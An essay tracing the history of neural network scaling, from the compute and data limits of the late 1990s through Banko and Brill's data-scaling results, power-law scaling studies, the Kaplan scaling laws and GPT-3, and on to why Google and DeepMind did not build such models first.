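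The computer cost $55 million, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE ASCI Teraflops Computer Fully Running for First Time*, and it ran for nine years. That is about $118,000 a week before electricity, cooling and staff, or about $350,000 a week if we spread the price over only the three years when it was the fastest in the world. Designing a new kind of network takes more than one run. Fifty week-long trial runs would have cost about $6 million even at the lower rate, on a machine the government had bought to simulate nuclear weapons.

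The strongest evidence that compute was within reach is a much cheaper machine. In 2000 Douglas Aberdeen, Jonathan Baxter and Robert Edwards built a cluster of 196 ordinary Pentium III processors for $150,913. *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* describes how they used it to train a network with 1.73 million weights to read printed Japanese characters, at a sustained 163 billion operations a second. At that speed, the cluster could have done the arithmetic for training AlexNet in about 35 days. But AlexNet had 35 times as many parameters, so communication between the machines would have been more of a burden, and the character-reading network still had an error rate of 33%.

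Better designs could also have made up for slow machines. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* tracks how much compute it takes to match AlexNet's accuracy, and by 2019 that amount had fallen 44-fold. With the designs of 2019, the cluster would have needed less than a day and the 1998 workstation about eleven months at peak speed. But researchers found those designs by running many experiments on far faster machines, so this doesn't show that anyone could have found them in 1998.

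Even with a free supercomputer, researchers in 1998 would not have had enough photographs. Google's image search did not open until 2001. Li estimated that students would need 18 years to label all of ImageNet, but the contest used only about a twelfth of its images, which students could have labelled in a year and a half at the same rate. A well-funded group could probably have done this by about 2004 if it had thought a large dataset worth the trouble. Understanding AI quotes Li as saying that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data", so the data was lacking partly because researchers did not see its value.

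### Which techniques needed large experiments

Rectified units, better starting weights and dropout came into wide use around 2010 to 2012. Researchers could have discovered all three with far less compute than AlexNet used.

Dropout is the clearest case of a technique that did not depend on scale, since Karpathy saw its benefit in a network with fewer than 10,000 parameters. Rectified units alone made no substantial difference to that network, so someone who tried them in 1989 might well have abandoned them. They matter more in deeper networks and on harder images, but LeCun's group found a large gain from a similar change on Caltech-101, with about 3,000 training photographs. The 1998 cheque-reading paper already contained a partial recipe for starting weights, and Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio improved it in 2010 using small images and at most five hidden layers. The techniques that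 did depend on scale came later. Karpathy names shortcuts around layers and methods that keep signals at a steady size between layers, which mostly help much larger networks.

OpenAI lists other inventions that needed little compute. The variational autoencoder, a 2013 method for training a network to generate new examples, took fewer than 5 × 10¹⁴ operations. The 1998 workstation could have performed them in two weeks at peak speed.

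So the techniques were late partly because few people were looking for them. Slow computers also held back the search, because most ideas for improving a network fail and researchers have to test many to find one that works. Karpathy's laptop could finish almost 3,000 training runs in the three days that one took in 1989.

### Moravec's forecasts

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued since the 1970s that slow hardware was holding AI back. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, which seems to detect edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The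 brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 million MIPS. He predicted from the falling price of computers that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s.

Moravec thought AI had progressed slowly because most researchers were stuck at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computers became vastly cheaper in those years, but AI groups multiplied and their budgets shrank, so they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. By 1998 a typical program had 500 MIPS available. Moravec also expected learning to displace hand-written rules as computers improved, and pointed out that programs for reading printed text had already switched to learning.

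Moravec's hardware forecast was good. A graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2022 for $1,599 peaks at about 80 trillion operations a second, close to his 100 trillion. But he had revised the forecast several times. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in 1974 he put the requirement at a trillion operations a second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could get there in ten years. He later raised that estimate a hundredfold. The forecast is therefore stronger evidence for the general idea that ability follows hardware than for any particular date.

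OpenAI's later data show no sign of the thirty-year freeze in computing power that Moravec described. The compute used for well-known learning systems doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012. Both accounts may be right, because OpenAI picked headline results and Moravec was describing the computers most researchers had. If so, some people could get more compute than the typical laboratory had.

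In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked Moravec why, if computer power determined the rate of progress, the field should not fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered that giving the equipment of 99% of laboratories to the remaining 1% would put them only about seven years ahead, and that the political fallout would probably cut the field's funding by 90%. He added that a handful of researchers could not make enough attempts, since many discoveries depend on luck. Hanson also objected that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from areas that many researchers had avoided because they obviously needed fast computers, and that progress elsewhere might depend more on accumulated knowledge.

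Moravec told another commentator that he preferred more specialised methods over neural networks for robots. So someone could be right about hardware in 1998 and still not back the direction that would make the best use of it.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term *hardware lottery* for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks were lucky in this sense, because the chips that suited them were built for video games.

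Researchers tried to build their own parallel machines, which do many calculations at once. Moravec recalls that in robotics such projects took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers were just as fast and cheaper. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so long communicating that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. The games market solved this problem because it funded a new generation of parallel chips every year or two, regardless of what AI researchers thought of them.

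Hooker worries that the same thing is happening again. Chip makers now design for today's neural networks, so unusual designs such as capsule networks, which handle units in groups, run badly on widely available chips. A more recent post from SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, gives the opposing view that deep learning "won fair and square" because it delivered results on powerful hardware.

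The disagreement is mostly about whether neural networks deserved to win. Hooker's account is a good explanation of when they could have won. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who disputes much else in the usual history, also emphasizes hardware, and titles one section of his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) "It's the Hardware, Stupid!" But luck in hardware does not explain why researchers were slow to use graphics chips once they could program them.

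### A verdict by period

From 1995 to 2005, low investment in neural networks was largely defensible. Training AlexNet would have taken a workstation decades, the supercomputers that could have done it were in use for other work, and nobody had a million labelled photographs. Doubling the number of neural network researchers in 1997 would probably have led to better digit readers and an earlier discovery of dropout. Those advances would have been worthwhile, but research on SVMs was also producing useful results.

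However, a determined group might have started with a cluster like the one from 2000, found the missing techniques on small networks and collected photographs along the way. It could perhaps have built something like AlexNet several years earlier. LeCun's group had already reported that more data and bigger networks helped. This argument counts against the reviewers and colleagues who discouraged such work altogether. It is a weaker argument for spending millions, because no result before 2004 showed that the gains on small images would carry over to photographs.

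The case that researchers made a mistake is stronger for the years from about 2006 to 2011. Programmers could now use graphics chips, which by 2009 had cut training time from weeks to about a day. A capable student with some graphics cards could have run a serious test on photographs. Yet Timothy B. Lee, who wrote the Understanding AI history, took an AI course at Princeton in the autumn of 2008, while Li's team was assembling ImageNet in the same building, and came away thinking neural networks were a backwater.

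Vision researchers had little time to act. The first ImageNet contest took place in 2010, and the graphics card that AlexNet used went on sale that November. AlexNet won the contest less than two years later. The field was arguably late by a year or two at most, and sceptics changed their minds about as fast as the evidence came in. That makes the mistake less serious, but the test by then required so few resources that even a one-in-ten chance of success would have justified several groups trying it.

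## Early evidence that language systems improve with scale, 2001 to 2017

Around 2000, hundreds of billions of words were available online, but researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, usually trained their programs on a million or fewer. Many used the Penn Treebank, about a million words of mostly newspaper text in which annotators had marked the grammar of each sentence. Even at an annual workshop on "very large corpora", the average training set was no bigger in 2000 than in 1995.

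### A billion words of easily confused pairs

Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft wanted a better grammar checker. Before designing new learning methods, they tried training existing ones on far more text. Their 2001 paper, *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, describes a task in which a program must fill a gap in a sentence by choosing between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Nobody has to label the training examples, because well-edited text already contains the right word. Language models have the same advantage, since the text shows which word comes next.

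Banko and Brill collected a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this task. They trained each method on growing portions of the collection and tested it on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words. The worst method, when trained on about 20 million words, beat the best method trained on one million.

Banko and Brill point out in *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* that more data also changed how the methods ranked. Their simplest program picked whichever word it had most often seen between the same two neighbours. It was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. The method that came last at a million words improved a great deal with more data. Most NLP papers of the time reported that one method narrowly beat others on a million words or fewer, and Banko and Brill saw no reason to expect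 such results to hold on larger collections. They proposed putting more effort into collecting text and less into comparing methods.

They also examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of these, the sentence contained a helpful word that had never appeared in the training text, so more text might fix them. In 42%, the nearby words that the program used were not enough to determine the answer, so more text would not help.

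Most language tasks needed human labels, however. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the part of speech of every word in a billion-word collection would cost $15 million at $10 an hour. They also tried having programs label new text. In choosing between "then" and "than", this raised accuracy from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words, but with 500 million, accuracy fell to 95.9%. Training on correct labels for all billion words gave 98.8%.

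### Log-linear trends and power laws

Banko and Brill called their curves *log-linear*, meaning that each tenfold increase in data adds about the same number of percentage points of accuracy. Under a *power law*, each tenfold increase instead multiplies the error by the same factor. The formula is error = a × n⁻ᵇ, where n is the amount of data and a larger b means faster improvement. If b were 0.2, for example, ten times the data would multiply the error by 10⁻⁰·², or about 0.63.

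| Training words | Error, log-linear trend | Error, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 20% |
| 10 million | 15% | 12.6% |
| 100 million | 10% | 8.0% |
| 1 billion | 5% | 5.0% |
| 10 billion | 0% | 3.2% |

Noisy measurements would make these trends hard to tell apart over the first four rows. But the log-linear trend has to end, because an error rate cannot go below zero. A power law can continue for longer, until only unavoidable errors remain.

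Both curves seem to flatten on a graph with a linear horizontal axis. Under the log-linear trend, going from one to two million words removes 1.5 points of error, while going from nine to ten million removes only 0.2. Banko and Brill drew such a graph for one method up to a million words, and warned that it could lead readers to think there was little left to gain. Earlier studies of programs that analyse grammar had produced similar curves.

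### Counting words on the web

Google took the idea much further in machine translation, where a language model helps to choose the most natural wording. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, trained an *n-gram* language model on up to two trillion words. An n-gram model predicts a word by counting which words followed the same few words in the training text.

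Most possible word sequences never occur in any training text, so an n-gram model needs a rule for scoring unseen ones. The best rule, Kneser-Ney smoothing, moves some probability from seen sequences to unseen ones, but requires a lot of computation on huge collections. Brants and colleagues used a cruder rule called Stupid Backoff. Suppose that "sat" followed "the old cat" in 10 of that phrase's 50 appearances. It then scores 0.2. If "sat" never followed those three words, the program drops the earliest word, scores "sat" after "old cat" instead, and multiplies that score by 0.4. The scores do not add up to one, as probabilities should. Yet translation quality with Stupid Backoff approached that of Kneser-Ney smoothing as the training text grew.

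In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) used Google's experience to make a general case for large datasets. In 2006 the company had published counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text. The text was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, unlike the tidy million-word Brown Corpus that researchers had used for decades, but Halevy and his coauthors thought its size more than made up for the errors. Pereira (2009), announcing the article on Google's research blog, urged colleagues to stop acting as if their goal were to write elegant theories.

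In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy and colleagues advised researchers to "follow the data" and learn from unlabelled text, because there is so much more of it than labelled text. Later language models did learn from unlabelled text. But the article also recommended keeping all the data in a model that grows with it, such as a table of counts, instead of summarising it in a fixed set of parameters. Researchers who followed this advice literally in 2009 would have built bigger tables rather than bigger neural networks.

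### One curve, two readings

Turchi, De Bie and Cristianini (2008) saw the same kind of curve and drew the opposite conclusion. In *Learning Performance of a Machine Translation System*, they measured how Moses, a widely used translation program, improved with more data. They concluded that neither larger datasets nor new statistical methods were likely to help much, and wrote of a "performance wall". They mostly blamed Zipf's law, the observation that a few words are very common and most are rare, which means each new batch of text mainly repeats words the program already handles well. They suggested adding linguistic rules and letting the program choose which new examples to learn from.

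In *Learning to Translate*, Turchi (2012) reported that translation quality rose by a constant amount with each doubling of the data and called this a "fundamental limitation". Banko and Brill had found the same relationship and recommended more data.

If each doubling of the data brings one point, ten points take 1,024 times as much data, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what a doubling costs. When people have to produce the data, each doubling costs as much as all the data collected so far. Moses learned from sentences that humans had translated, so its users had good reason to be pessimistic. That reason did not apply to language models, which learn from raw text. Raw text is almost free, and the main cost of using it is computing. If the price of computing halves every two years, a constant budget buys one more point every two years.

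### Neural language models grow

*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) introduced a public benchmark a thousand times larger than the Penn Treebank. It is scored in *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 30 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. A standard n-gram model scored 67.6, and combining several kinds of model, including a recurrent neural network, cut this by 35%. The same improvement lowers the loss by only 10%, from about 4.2 to 3.8, so how large it looks depends on the measure used.

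Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, used LSTM networks to lower the best single-model perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0. Networks of the same design with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 units reached perplexities of 54.1, 48.2 and 43.7, and the best models were the largest that fitted into a GPU's memory. The best results took three weeks on 32 GPUs. Dropout alone lowered one large network's perplexity from 37.9 to 32.2, so size was not the only cause of the improvement. The previous record holder had about 20 times as many parameters, so parameter count was a poor guide to performance when designs differed.

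The next year another Google team looked for a way to add parameters without adding much computation. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, placed up to 131,072 small networks, called *experts*, between two LSTM layers. For each word, another small network scores the experts, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by score. A model with 4,096 experts takes about as much computation to run as one with four.

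On the billion-word benchmark, the 4,096 experts cut perplexity by 24%, but the gains were shrinking by the time the experts totaled a billion parameters. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that the dataset was too small, so they assembled 100 billion words of news. On this larger dataset, perplexity kept falling up to 68 billion parameters, where it was 39% lower than for an ordinary network that needed the same computation, but it rose at 137 billion. Extra parameters also helped more after 100 billion words of training than after 10 billion. The shrinking gains on the benchmark were therefore largely due to a shortage of data. The team's goal was to train a trillion parameters on a trillion words, which they thought should be possible with more hardware.

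They also tested their model on translation, using BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. It scored 26.0 from English to German, compared with 24.9 for Google's previous neural system and 20.7 for an older statistical system of the same general type as Moses. This is consistent with Turchi's expectation that the curve would keep its shape unless someone made major changes to the model.

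### Power laws in four domains

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such gains follow a regular law. The team at the Chinese company Baidu used about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips. For each task, they trained networks on a series of datasets, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the best model size for each one. Once the networks had enough data to do better than guessing, their error fell as a power law of dataset size on every task.

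| Task | Exponent b | Cut in error per doubling of data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.309 | 19.3% | 9 times as much |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 18.7% | 10 times as much |
| Translation | 0.128 | 8.5% | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 4.5% | 36,000 times as much |

The last two columns follow from each exponent b. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2⁻ᵇ, and halving the error takes 2 to the power 1/b times as much data.

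The first three rows of the table count wrong answers, while the last, for language modelling, uses the loss, which is a logarithm. This difference helps make language modelling look like the task that gains least from more data. Even Hestness and colleagues, who favoured scaling, wrote that language models would need "significantly more data" to improve significantly. But one doubling of the data lowers a loss of 4 to 3.82, which cuts the perplexity from about 55 to about 46, or by 16%. Halving the loss is also an unreasonable target, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

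Changing a network's design usually moved the whole curve up or down but left its slope almost the same. A better design therefore improved results once, while more data kept improving them. Banko and Brill had seen rankings change as data grew, but those rankings, like the ones on the image benchmarks, compared very different kinds of method.

The laws were easy to miss because networks trained on the larger datasets fell short of the trend until the team adjusted settings such as the learning rate. A less persistent group might have reported a plateau. The team also found that the best model size grew roughly as the dataset size to the power 0.7, so ten times the data required about five times the parameters. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) points out that researchers still lacked a formula for how much a larger model would lower the error. OpenAI published one for language models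 in 2020.

### Why the pessimistic reading prevailed

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers about how their field had changed. Many described a cycle in which a new method succeeds, researchers publish a wave of papers applying it to every available task, and they then study its flaws and try new designs until the next breakthrough. One recalled that earlier attempts at scaling had shown only "diminishing returns". Hindsight may have influenced these memories, because ChatGPT appeared in the month the interviews began. The sample was also mostly North American and excluded people who had left the field early.

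Many researchers doubted that counting words could lead to understanding. The Noisy Channel's *the unreasonable effectiveness of data* (2009), a blog post that collected early reactions to Halevy and colleagues, lists a reply titled "Strings are not Meanings". This was a strong objection to n-gram models. A program that processes five words at a time can't connect a pronoun to a name two sentences earlier, however much text it has counted. An LSTM can in principle make that connection, so the objection did not establish what larger neural networks would be unable to do.

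Models trained on the billion-word benchmark could not learn how one sentence leads to the next, because its makers had shuffled the sentences. It was also unclear in 2017 whether lower perplexity would bring other abilities. Jozefowicz and colleagues said only that better language models often, though not always, improved performance on tasks such as speech recognition and translation.

The Penn Treebank made large models look bad because it has only about a million words, which a big network can memorise. Jozefowicz and colleagues considered overfitting the main characteristic of the task and noted that many ideas that work on small datasets fail on larger ones. Under the Baidu team's rule for model size, a dataset a thousand times smaller needs a network about 125 times smaller. A student who tried a larger network on the Treebank would have spent most of the effort on preventing memorisation.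 Researchers nevertheless competed for the best Treebank scores for years. Some of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees blamed this focus on scores for the neglect of neural networks before 2011, while others said that measuring results had helped the field abandon elegant methods that did not work.

Few universities could have run the larger experiments. All the main results from Banko and Brill onwards came from Microsoft, Google or Baidu. If a graphics chip cost $1 an hour to rent, the three-week run by Jozefowicz and colleagues would have cost about $16,000, and the Baidu study about $440,000. A university group might have afforded the three-week run once, but not the many trials needed to find a good design. One interviewee recalled that everybody knew Google's system was better because it ran on the entire internet, and that reviewers did not require others to match it. This was fair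 to researchers with small budgets, but it also made it easy to attribute Google's results to its wealth and not treat them as evidence about which methods work.

Scaling also earned academics little prestige. Most interviewees gave low status to applying a known method that was likely to succeed, and some saw enlarging a model as that kind of work. A minority disagreed, because training large models takes difficult engineering and recent ones had produced surprising results. Hestness and colleagues had recommended scaling because it was predictable, whereas finding a better design often depends on "unreliable epiphany". Predictability helps a company that wants a better product, but a surprising result is more useful to an academic who needs a publishable idea.

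## The decision to scale language models, 2017 to 2020

OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that opened in 2015, had more money for experiments than a university group. In April 2017 its researchers reported on an LSTM network trained only to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, which took a month on four graphics chips. One of the network's 4,096 units, the "sentiment neuron", came to track whether a review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews. A simple classifier that used all the units beat the best published systems at judging the tone of sentences from film reviews. This was an early sign that predicting text could produce abilities nobody had trained for, though a modest one, because the reviewer's opinion is among the most useful things to know when predicting the rest of a review.

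### The Transformer

In June 2017 researchers at Google introduced the *Transformer*, the design behind nearly all later large language models. It processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called *attention* updates each token's numbers using information from the tokens before it.

1. From each token's list, the layer uses learned weights to compute three new lists: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*.
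2. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token so far, including its own, and divides by the square root of the list's length. This gives each of those tokens a score s.
3. It turns the scores into shares that add up to one, by dividing each eˢ by the sum of them all. Two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 get shares of 0.88 and 0.12.
4. It averages the values in those proportions, and a small ordinary network processes the result.

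An LSTM must finish one token before starting the next, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in a row, however many chips are available. A Transformer can process all 1,000 positions at once during training, because the whole passage is available from the start. Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which suits graphics chips. Information from a distant token also arrives in one step instead of hundreds, so the error signal is less likely to vanish on the way back. But each layer compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a passage roughly quadruples the comparisons.

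### From GPT-1 to Turing-NLG

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, traces how Transformer language models had grown. The table uses the paper's rounded model sizes.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 100 million |
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 300 million |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
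| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | September 2019 | 8 billion |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |

GPT-1 learned to predict text by training on several thousand unpublished books. OpenAI then *fine-tuned* it (continued its training on labelled examples of one task) for each of twelve tasks, and it set records on nine. BERT, which learned by filling in missing words, did better still. Its success set off what *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) calls a "gold rush" towards larger models.

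OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had voted for. The researchers tested the model on tasks without fine-tuning it. It could translate a little between French and English, although its training text contained only about 10 megabytes of French. It scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, but correctly answered only 4% of a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. Brown and colleagues describe such results as far inferior to those of fine-tuning.

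By early 2020, three large companies had built language models five to eleven times the size of GPT-2, but the gains from size seemed to be shrinking. Turing-NLG got 68% right on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, only 1.5 points more than Megatron-LM, a model half its size. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues cited this result in April 2020 when they argued that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

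### The scaling laws of January 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had meanwhile measured the trend under controlled conditions. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. With plenty of data, the loss of a model with N parameters was close to

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)⁰·⁰⁷⁶.

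Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶, or 0.95. The team found similar power laws for data and compute. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. So a laboratory could spend its money on larger models without first searching for a better shape.

Kaplan and colleagues also used the laws to work out how to divide additional compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about five times larger and only twice as much data. The earlier Baidu study had implied that data should grow faster than the model, and later research supported using more data relative to model size than Kaplan and colleagues had recommended.

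The paper also warned that its laws for compute and data eventually contradict each other, because the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows when data grows so slowly with compute. The two curves cross at about 10,000 *petaflop/s-days* and a trillion parameters, although the team thought these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

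### GPT-3

GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 and over 100 times as many parameters. It trained on 300 billion tokens. Three-fifths of them came from a filtered archive of the web, and the rest from Reddit-linked pages, books and Wikipedia. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total was

6 × 175 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations,

or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions and found that the power law continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. The essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives the fitted formula as

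loss = 2.57 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁴⁸,

where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. For GPT-3, 3,640⁻⁰·⁰⁴⁸ is about 0.675, and the loss is 2.57 × 0.675 ≈ 1.73. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁴⁸ ≈ 0.895, so each tenfold increase cuts it by about a tenth. Halving it would take nearly two million times the compute.

The researchers tested GPT-3 mainly by *few-shot prompting*, which meant putting 10 to 100 solved examples of a task in front of a new case and letting the model continue the text, without changing any weights. It answered 71% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA correctly, compared with 60.5% for the best fine-tuned version of T5. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, it scored 81.5 even without examples. About 80 people tried to distinguish its short news articles from real ones and were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

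The LAMBADA result partly supports the sceptics' arithmetic. At 1.5 points per doubling, a model ten times the size of Turing-NLG should get about 73%, and GPT-3 got 76% without examples. But it got 86% when the prompt contained solved fill-in-the-blank examples, and there was no sign of that gain in the earlier curve.

### Why the loss did not show which abilities would appear

Loss is an average over all tokens, and an ability may affect very few of them. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1% to 100%. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 100, or about 4.6, but the average loss falls by less than 0.0005, so the loss curve looks the same even though the model has learned arithmetic.

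Kaplan and colleagues had anticipated the problem when they compared loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth without showing which technologies are behind it. On LAMBADA, the same fill-in-the-blank prompts lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by 10%. Other abilities did not appear at all. GPT-3, for example, did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively what GPT-3 would be able to do.

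### Conviction and doubt

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known general argument for relying on compute. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), described the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers built their own knowledge into a system, which was satisfying and helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and a simpler method that could use far more computation overtook the system. He thought researchers kept making this mistake because they planned as if the available computation were fixed, although it grows enormously in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

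The essay supports general methods but doesn't single out language models. Sutton named search and learning as the methods that scale, and predicting human text is only one way to learn. He has since said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" (quoted in slides by Rogers, 2026).

At OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei were the main believers in scale. Gwern quotes Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet, as saying that the ideas behind deep learning already existed, but people lacked data, compute and the "conviction" that combining them would work. Amodei has said in interviews that he formed his view while working on speech recognition at Baidu, where larger models and more data kept improving the results. But Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, recalls that some colleagues thought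 reinforcement learning might be a dead end until OpenAI taught a system to play the video game Dota 2 by greatly scaling up known methods. OpenAI's confidence in scale therefore came partly from its own experiments.

Gwern's essay turned this outlook into an explicit claim, the *scaling hypothesis*. It holds that once a design scales well, training ever larger networks on enough varied data will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour eventually becomes the easiest way to lower the loss. A network first learns which letters are common, then words, then grammar. The remaining errors are about things like whether ice cream melts in a freezer, and correcting them requires something like knowledge of the world. Gwern admits that this argument had never convinced him, because although perfect prediction might require understanding, nothing guaranteed that a network would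 get near perfect prediction with existing text and computers.

Critics doubted that prediction led to understanding. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in early 2020 that GPT-2 wrote fluently without any stable idea of what it was describing, and that more data would not fix this. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, because it has no access to what the words refer to. Even Brown and colleagues expected that scaling pure prediction would "hit limits", and suggested adding images or human feedback. They noticed that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

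The blogger nost (2021) makes a narrower objection, which is easier to test, in *larger language models may disappoint you*. He accepts that loss will keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of human abilities, but he doubts that each affordable increase in compute makes models noticeably more intelligent. Enthusiasts answered by pointing to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which Gwern describes as a halving of the loss. Gwern seems to have compared GPT-2's loss in base-2 logarithms with GPT-3's in natural ones. In the same units, the loss fell by a quarter, from about 2.30 to 1.73. If a smaller fall brought the new abilities, that helps the enthusiasts, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different test texts.

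### Why Google and DeepMind did not build it first

Google had invented the Transformer, and both Google and its sister company DeepMind had ample computing power, but Gwern thinks they lacked belief in scaling. On his reading, the research group Google Brain cared too much about near-term products, while DeepMind expected to build intelligence by finding a new algorithm for each of the brain's functions. He thinks OpenAI bet on scale because it could not compete with DeepMind's approach. He inferred this from the laboratories' publications and researchers' posts on Twitter.

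Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, says that his new colleagues began scaling up language models for alignment research soon after he arrived, months before the GPT-3 paper. He adds that GPT-3 gave the work "an organizational push". At Google, Noam Shazeer's team had been aiming since 2017 to build networks of experts with a trillion parameters. DeepMind and Google both had people who believed in scale, but neither had yet fully committed to it.

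Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies, supports Gwern on the main point. It concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers, but were held back because they didn't realise how useful large language models were or how predictably the models improved.

Gwern's forecast was less accurate than his diagnosis. He expected rivals to be too set in their ways to follow OpenAI until it was too late, and noted on 26 October 2020 that nobody else had announced a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters. DeepMind began training the 280-billion-parameter Gopher the next month but did not publish it until December 2021. For over a year, outsiders who judged DeepMind's beliefs by its publications had outdated information.

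### Who could have paid

Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million. Rethink Priorities estimates $12 million for the final run and $49 million for all computing, including trials, with a plausible range of $15 million to $130 million for the total. A bug had left some test material in the training data, but Brown and colleagues explain that retraining the model would have cost OpenAI too much.

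DeepMind could have afforded GPT-3 more easily. It lost £477 million in 2019, more than ten times the $49 million estimate for GPT-3, and in 2017 it had trained AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, with roughly half the compute later used for GPT-3. Google, Microsoft and Amazon each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development. University groups had no realistic way to pay for such a model, and Rethink Priorities is 85% confident that none built a comparable one on its own in the two years after GPT-3.

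In July 2020 the researcher Andy Jones argued that this gap amounted to a *hardware overhang*, meaning that the hardware for a far more capable system already existed but nobody had used it to build one. He thought a large company could pay $1 billion for a model 100 times the scale of GPT-3, and expected projects of that size within months. Nine months later he conceded that events had fallen well short of his forecast, and that persuading the people who controlled the budgets was much harder than he had thought.

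Those people also had a technical reason to hesitate, because Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that their scaling laws would probably break down at only about three times GPT-3's compute. That was a good reason not to jump straight to 100 times GPT-3's compute, but it didn't justify Google stopping at 11 billion parameters in 2019. Even a modest chance that the trend would continue justified a company of Google's size spending $50 million to find out, so holding back was probably a mistake at the time.

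The overhang did not go back very far, however. Gwern suggests that the world could have built GPT-3 "decades ago" with enough money, but training it would have taken ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, over 9,000 years at its benchmark speed.

### Reception and imitation

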